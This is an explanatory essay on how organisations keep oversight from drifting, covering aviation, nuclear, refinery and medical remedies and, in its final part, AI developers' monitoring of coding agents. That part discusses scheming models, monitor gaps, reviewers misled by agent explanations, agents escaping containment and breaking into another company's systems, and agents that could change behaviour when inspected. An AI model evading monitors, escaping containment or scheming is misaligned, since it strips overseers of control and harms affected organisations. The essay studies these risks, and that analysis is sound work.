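Many airports respond with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. The airport keeps the scores, and European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

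Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport had seen over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners with better scores also did better in the covert tests. The researchers estimated that if an average screener caught 79 per cent of the real items, one who scored a standard deviation higher would catch about 85 per cent.

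This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but it does not show that planting images makes screeners better. To show that, a study would have to compare screening with and without planted images. There is some reason to doubt that planting them helps, because the airport planted images in 2.9 per cent of bags, which still leaves threats about as rare as in the experiments where people missed more of them.

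The remedy also became measurably less effective over time. Screeners caught more planted images each year, perhaps because they had improved or because they recognised the pictures. Once nearly everyone scored highly, it was harder to tell from the scores which screeners were better. A moderately reliable score required 93 images per screener at first and 189 four years later. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images before the average score reaches 90 per cent.

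Some planted threat images are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, the same researchers (2025) estimated that without badly aligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of planted threats instead of 11.7 per cent.

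### Watching normal flights

Even a skilled pilot may be unable to tell that a whole airline is drifting. Several remedies are meant to make the safety boundary visible, as Rasmussen advised.

In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit behind the pilots on ordinary flights and record the hazards, the crew's mistakes and how the crew handled them. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. The airline promises not to use the observations against individual pilots, because crews who feared punishment would fly as they do in a test. If observers find that most crews skip a step, the airline learns that practice no longer matches the procedure and can decide which to change.

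Continental Airlines carried out one of these audits in 1996, changed its training, and repeated the audit in 2000. The second audit found better use of checklists and fewer unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up shortly before landing. This is encouraging, but the airline had no comparison group and changed other things in those four years. Crews also know that an observer is sitting behind them, which may affect how they fly.

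Flight-data monitoring does not need an observer. Software checks the recordings from every flight and flags those that exceeded a limit, such as a maximum rate of descent near the ground. This can show a trend across thousands of flights, but not why a crew descended so fast. The method's weak point is that if engineers raise the limit, the number of flagged flights falls immediately, even though crews are flying the same way.

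Experimental evidence indicates that feedback from flight data changes what pilots do. In 2014 the economists Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe randomly assigned 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic to different kinds of feedback on how they saved fuel. Captains who received personal targets used the fuel-saving methods more often. The comparison group also improved after learning of the study. An airline might get a similar response from feedback on unstable approaches, but the experiment did not test safety.

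### Reports without punishment

Flight data cannot record a misunderstanding between two people, so airlines also need staff to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes the names before sharing it. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The government set up the reporting system in 1976, after an airliner hit a hill near Washington. Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same hill after a similar misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

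Denmark provides the clearest evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected. Its air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001 parliament passed a law that kept reports confidential and shielded the people who made them, and controllers filed more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase must have come from incidents that would previously have gone unreported. It is much harder to say whether the extra reports prevented accidents.

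The same sensitivity makes reporting fragile. In 2008 American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed for months because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline. Reporting can also continue but lose its value if nobody has the time or authority to act on the reports.

### Process safety indicators and alarm limits

Refineries needed a better measure than the injury rate that had reassured BP before Texas City. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts warning signs into four tiers:

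- serious releases of hazardous material;
- smaller releases;
- occasions when a safety device had to act or the plant left its safe limits;
- signs of poor discipline, such as overdue inspections.

Companies report only the two tiers of releases publicly, so outsiders learn that the margin has shrunk only after a leak. Publishing the other tiers would give earlier warning, but it would also give managers a reason to make the numbers look good. Extending an inspection's deadline, as Alaska Airlines did with its wear checks, removes the inspection from the overdue list just as completing it would.

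Engineers have also set limits on alarms. A British guide from 1999, which followed the explosion at Milford Haven, recommends no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Later standards define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Each operator at Milford Haven was receiving alarms at about 12 times that rate.

A plant can easily show that it has reduced its alarms, but whether this made it safer depends on how it did so. Removing an alarm that requires no action helps the operator, while raising the level at which a useful one sounds leaves less time to respond. An auditor who sees only the alarm rate cannot tell which happened without a record of why each alarm exists and how many minutes it gives the operator to act. No study seems to have compared accident rates at plants that adopted either the indicators or the alarm limits with those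 at plants that did not.

### Engineers with the power to refuse

Information about a danger is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened before the Potomac collision. Some remedies therefore give the power to stop work to people who are not responsible for its cost or schedule.

The US Navy has the best record with this approach. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the last of these, the Thresher, sank with 129 people on board, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Engineers outside the project's management must approve any departure from the technical requirements, and a separate group checks the evidence that workers met them.

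The Navy has lost no submarine certified under SUBSAFE; the Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified. At the earlier loss rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now, so luck cannot explain the change. Better designs and materials could explain part of it, since the early submarines were far more primitive, and there is no navy that modernised in the same way without the programme to use as a comparison.

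After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to decide on all waivers of technical requirements. NASA adopted a weaker version. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved it anyway, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted his decision, and the shuttle returned safely.

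The objection reached the person in charge, unlike the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch. But the right to object is a different safeguard from the power to refuse, and an organisation under pressure may keep an engineer's title while removing that power. The safe return does not show who was right, for the same reason that earlier safe returns did not.

### Inspectors, peers and investigators

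An outside inspector who sees the problem can also stop the work. The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They can walk into the control room unannounced and notice small changes that a visiting team would miss. They can also get used to those changes, or to the people making them, so the NRC moves them to another site after seven years at most. Being on site was not enough at Davis-Besse, where the inspector knew about the acid on the reactor lid.

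Nobody has assigned resident inspectors to plants at random. The nearest test comes from California, where the safety regulator chose some ordinary workplaces to inspect at random. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more. The study is unusually strong evidence that inspection changes what organisations do, but it concerns injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

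The US nuclear industry also inspects itself through an institute, INPO, which sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other plants, so they know where a colleague is likely to take shortcuts. INPO cannot close a plant, but it gives each one a rating that affects its insurance premiums. Chief executives hear these ratings in front of one another. Companies accept this because a serious accident at any plant would threaten them all.

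In 1980, automatic systems shut down the average American reactor about seven times. By 2000 this happened less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and plants improved their training over the same period. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. That may make staff franker, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers have become lenient.

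Accident investigators also need independence because the regulator may be part of the cause. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in 1975, and the board has since criticised the FAA after many crashes, including Alaska Airlines flight 261. The evidence for independence consists mostly of such cases. Investigators usually arrive after the damage is done, and the agencies that receive their recommendations can reject them or take years to respond.

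### Reviewing a cut in staff

A refinery that replaces a valve with a different type must first review the hazards, a procedure called management of change. The procedure often does not cover staffing changes. US rules, in force since 1992, list changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not to staffing or budgets. After Texas City, the CSB asked OSHA to add organisational changes. OSHA responded in 2009 with an interpretation that requires a review of a staffing change if it affects one of the listed items.

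Britain's safety regulator recommends that, before cutting a crew, a company work through its worst plausible emergencies with the staff who would be on shift. The staff have to show that they could notice the problem, work out its cause and act in the time available. At Texas City, a review based on a start-up would have shown the shortage of operators much more clearly than BP's staffing estimate for normal conditions.

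These reviews can fail in two predictable ways. A company may hold one after its leaders have promised the savings, when it is too late to reject the cuts. Or it may compare each cut with the previous staffing level, so that five small reductions pass although nobody would have approved them together. Judging every cut against the original emergency exercise would deal with the second problem. As with the process safety indicators, the argument for staffing reviews rests on accidents, not on a comparison of plants that hold reviews with plants that don't.

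### When oversight becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades because the original design and later modifications had put fuel close to the pipe.

The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to identify the hazards and show that they are under control. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed it for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report.

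BAE handed over the safety case with about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without having read the reports properly. Haddon-Cave thought all three organisations had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document that belief, although its purpose was to test it.

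A manufacturer's analysis, a customer's review and an independent adviser nominally gave the Nimrod three layers of protection, but they failed together because they shared an assumption. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for distracting the ministry from airworthiness. His review led to a separate Military Aviation Authority, in which people outside the chain of command for operations and budgets had the power to refuse.

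Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae looked for the same problem in routine safety audits. They found that most of the corrective actions auditors requested dealt with documents and the management system, and few changed a physical hazard. An auditor might find that a risk assessment lacks a signature, ask for one, and close the finding when it arrives, without anyone looking at the machine. Managers then receive a report of problems found and fixed, which can leave them more confident than they should be.

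The research shows what auditors ask for, but not how much safer a different audit would have made the sites. Paperwork can also matter to safety: no inspector checked Boeing's door plug because a record was missing. The criticism applies to audits that check documents only against other documents, and never against the equipment.

Changing whom the auditor works for can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For one group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as within the legal limit when it was not, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, but each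 made the auditor's report depend more on the plant's actual emissions and less on what the plant wanted reported.

### How the evidence ranks

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence on each one rules out other explanations, with the strongest evidence first. A low-ranked remedy may still work, but the evidence on it is weak.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Workplaces chosen at random | Measured injuries, not major accidents, and did not test resident inspectors |
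| Auditors whom the plant neither chooses nor pays | Plants assigned at random | Measured pollution, not accidents |
| Training with automation failures | Randomised experiments | Tested only on individuals, for a few hours |
| Returning control at intervals | Experiments, with a modest average benefit | Tested mainly on individuals, with no measure of long-term skill |
| Protected reporting | Very large rise in reports after a change in the law | Effect on accidents unknown |
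| Independent technical authority | Submarine losses before and after | No comparison group |
| Planted images | Scores predict results in covert tests | Tested only on individuals, and not compared with screening without them |
| Hand-flying on normal flights | Short-haul pilots compared with long-haul pilots | Tested only on individuals, in groups that may differ in other ways |
| Cockpit observers and flight-data monitoring | One airline before and after, and an experiment on fuel use | No comparison of safety between airlines |
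| Industry peer review | Fewer reactor shutdowns over 20 years | No comparison group |
| Process safety indicators, alarm limits, separate investigators and staffing reviews | Lessons from accidents | No known comparison with an alternative |

Regulators could fill some of these gaps cheaply when they change a rule. The NRC, for example, could randomly choose which plants keep their annual engineering inspection for the first three years of its new schedule, then inspect every plant equally thoroughly and count the faults. That would be too soon to detect any effect on meltdowns, but it would show whether plants let more problems build up when inspectors come less often.

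## Evidence from organisations that hand work to AI

The industries that developed these remedies had decades of accidents to learn from. Companies began handing substantial work to AI only a few years ago, and much of what is written about drift in these companies is therefore inferred from the industrial cases. A few studies have also measured how people behave once an AI does part of their job.

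### Losing control of a well-behaved model

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A team of outside reviewers assessed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). One danger they describe is that people could lose control of even a well-behaved model by relying on it too much.

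In their account, a team first gives the model low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation. The model does them well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less. The model then takes over senior engineers' tasks and eventually writes most of the new software. A developer that also uses the model for AI research may let it explore new ways of training other models.

The reviewers argue that control requires people to know what state a system is in and to be able to intervene when it departs from its task. Staff who no longer understand their own software may not notice when something goes wrong, so being able to intervene is of little use. This can happen with a model that is able to act on its own, even if it has no hidden motive, and that ability is much of what makes the model worth buying.

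The reviewers call this "highly plausible" when oversight is not strong, and describe "expanding autonomy, contracting oversight, and eroding understanding" as a predictable pattern. They say that drift is well documented in safety-conscious industries but give no cases. The industrial record supports their claim about drift more than their claim about automation, because people at Alaska Airlines and Davis-Besse relaxed their checks without giving machines more of the work.

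### How several safeguards could weaken together

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in more detail in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They used public documents to model a generic AI developer whose staff write software with an AI agent, a program that can carry out a many-step task without a person directing each step. They applied three methods of hazard analysis from older industries to this model. One of these, the functional resonance analysis method, is used to find ways that ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause an accident even though nothing has failed.

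In the model, a programmer gives the agent a task, and the agent writes and runs the code. A reviewer, helped by automatic tests, decides whether the code goes into the company's software. A monitoring system examines the agent's sessions afterwards. Managers and safety staff set the rules for everyone, including the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the monitor's alarm threshold.

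One of the patterns Carlucci and colleagues describe is correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They keep the same review requirements while the number of proposed changes grows, and they forget to update the agent's instructions when a new model arrives. Each decision is reasonable, but they all stem from the same pressures, such as productivity, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust, so the safeguards weaken together. This resembles the three-layer plant in which one cut to the technicians' hours weakened every layer.

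A growing workload can erode oversight even if nobody relaxes a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's reviewers have 20 hours a day between them. If the number of proposed changes rises from 40 a day to 160, the time available for each falls from 30 minutes to seven and a half. A manager who counted completed reviews would see four times as many as before.

In another pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a reviewer reads the explanation an agent submits with its code before or alongside the code itself, and then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of working out independently what it does. If the explanation says that a change makes logging in faster, a reviewer may confirm that it is faster and miss that the new code also accepts expired passwords. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers who are not short of time, so hiring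 more reviewers would not solve it. A company could test this by planting the same faults in code for two groups of reviewers and hiding the explanation from one group.

Monitoring may not catch the fault in time either. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI's automated monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but its review arrives about 30 minutes after a session ends, by which time a reviewer may already have accepted the code. At Anthropic, another AI developer, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI said it had since extended it.

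Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of their patterns occurs. The functional resonance analysis method requires someone to observe how people actually work, but they had only documents about how the work is supposed to be done. They also used a language model to suggest patterns, and discarded some as unrealistic. The analysis is most useful as a guide to what companies should measure, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer and the time someone takes to respond to an alarm. They propose that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

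### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues make a stronger claim, that AI companies already show the mechanisms that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters. They identify four:

- Production pressure, because competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay.
- False assurance from prior success, because each release without a disaster seems to confirm that the tests were good enough.
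- Structural secrecy, because safety researchers may have information that does not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight, because developers define, carry out and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's staff certified parts of the 737 MAX.

"Erosion" may be the wrong word for the last of these, because most AI developers have tested their own models from the start and had little independent oversight to lose. Weak oversight is still dangerous, but it is evidence of drift only if it was once stronger.

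Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. A serious safeguard failed, but Barkett and colleagues do not show that people had gradually relaxed it beforehand.

Their other evidence is that safety researchers have left AI companies and criticised them in public, and that the companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies. They admit that this is consistent with organisations learning and adapting under difficult conditions, as well as with the normalisation of deviance. To tell which explanation is right, they suggest comparing successive versions of the policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if a company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is normalising deviance.

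This is a good test, but competitors release products so often that many policy revisions could follow a release by coincidence. If rivals made important releases at random about once a month, some 63 per cent of policy revisions would fall within a month after one by chance alone (1 − e^−1). Researchers would have to find a clearly higher share than that, and check whether those revisions loosened the policy.

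### What users of a coding agent check

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how closely people supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Newer users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used the agent for 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

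Anthropic interprets this as a different form of oversight. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the increase in interruptions is.

The interruption rate cannot settle this because it measures attention poorly. The data do not show when a user watches closely and sees no problem. Only about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. Users also interrupted because the agent was too slow or because they already had enough help to continue alone.

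The figures also compare users who may have differed from the start. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more to begin with.

People can also have good reason to intervene less. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the AI agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Showing that staff had become complacent would require counting the mistakes they missed.

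Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

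"Auto mode" is software that checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as risky. It blocked 89.0 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers as a second layer of protection would have raised that to only 89.6 per cent, because they caught six of the 116 commands the software missed.

Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers had no project to lose, so a programmer whose work was at risk might look harder than they did. But many real users had already stopped using the checks, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users were not assigned to a mode,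 so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. People now check fewer of the AI agent's steps, but dangerous commands are probably less likely to get through, because the human checks it replaced were so weak. Anthropic still advises people to personally review any high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems.

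The effect on oversight depends largely on how people use the attention they save. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission, so they seem to examine proposals more critically when they cover a whole piece of work. Users could also spend more time reviewing the finished code, which these figures do not cover. However, Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Unless those customers also spend more time reviewing, the average time spent reviewing each change falls by about a fifth.

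### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Approval figures cannot show whether people lose skill by working with AI. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In unaided procedures, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4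 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The detection rate with the software on makes this harder to interpret. With its help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that using AI made the doctors worse at unaided work and that the same effect exaggerated the software's benefit in the trials.

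The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred over a third of the patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

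Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when the software was off. If so, the problem would be one of attention, which people can recover faster than a lost skill.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of patients before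 the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. A simple calculation from those counts gives a 95 per cent range for the change, from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the software, and showed no significant change once it was gone.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. Their measure would also miss a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cites another long-term study as reassuring because unaided detection held up over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

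The Polish and Norwegian studies test whether the doctor becomes a weaker safeguard. Neither shows a hospital reducing its oversight, since a doctor still carried out every examination. So far, the results fit a temporary lapse of attention or a change in the patients better than a lasting loss of skill.

### Where the industrial analogy fails

Investigators could compare Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals with the manufacturer's original figure. AI developers have few such figures. Nobody has established how many minutes a person needs to review an agent's code, so it is hard to tell when a company has departed from a safe norm. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. The public record is also vague about who maintains the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to widen a model's use before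 an audit is complete, but none with authority to narrow it again. Companies may have assigned that job internally.

Organisations that hand work to AI are changing much faster than the older industries did. The greasing interval took 11 years to grow from 700 to about 2,550 flight hours. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Rules for supervising agents can therefore go out of date within months. But agents also make small mistakes every day, so their developers have far more failures to study than a reactor's operators do.

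An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while an AI developer replaces its models often. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can behave differently overnight, while the monitoring system is still tuned to the old one. The resulting gap in oversight opens suddenly rather than through gradual drift. Replacing a model also weakens the evidence from a good record. A thousand tasks without a serious failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent for that model on similar work, but not for its successor. Staff who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong may look for the new one's mistakes in the wrong places. However, a company that treats each new model as unproven can use the replacement to restore checks it had relaxed.

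The functional resonance analysis method that Carlucci and colleagues used also assumes that variation comes from people and equipment working as well as they can in imperfect conditions. An AI agent that adapted to avoid monitoring would break that assumption. Checks that work well against accidents might fail against such an agent because, unlike a corroding pipe, it could change its behaviour when inspected.

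Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are also more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Many employ safety teams and publish research on how their own models could cause harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

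By its own account, OpenAI did the opposite of what NASA did with the shuttle's damaged seals. Awareness may still not be enough, because BP's managers knew the Texas City refinery was dangerous and kept cutting costs. The pause also came soon after the failures, when caution is easiest. The evidence against drift would be stronger if OpenAI kept the extra monitoring after the model had worked for a year without trouble, or relaxed it only after tests showed that less was enough.
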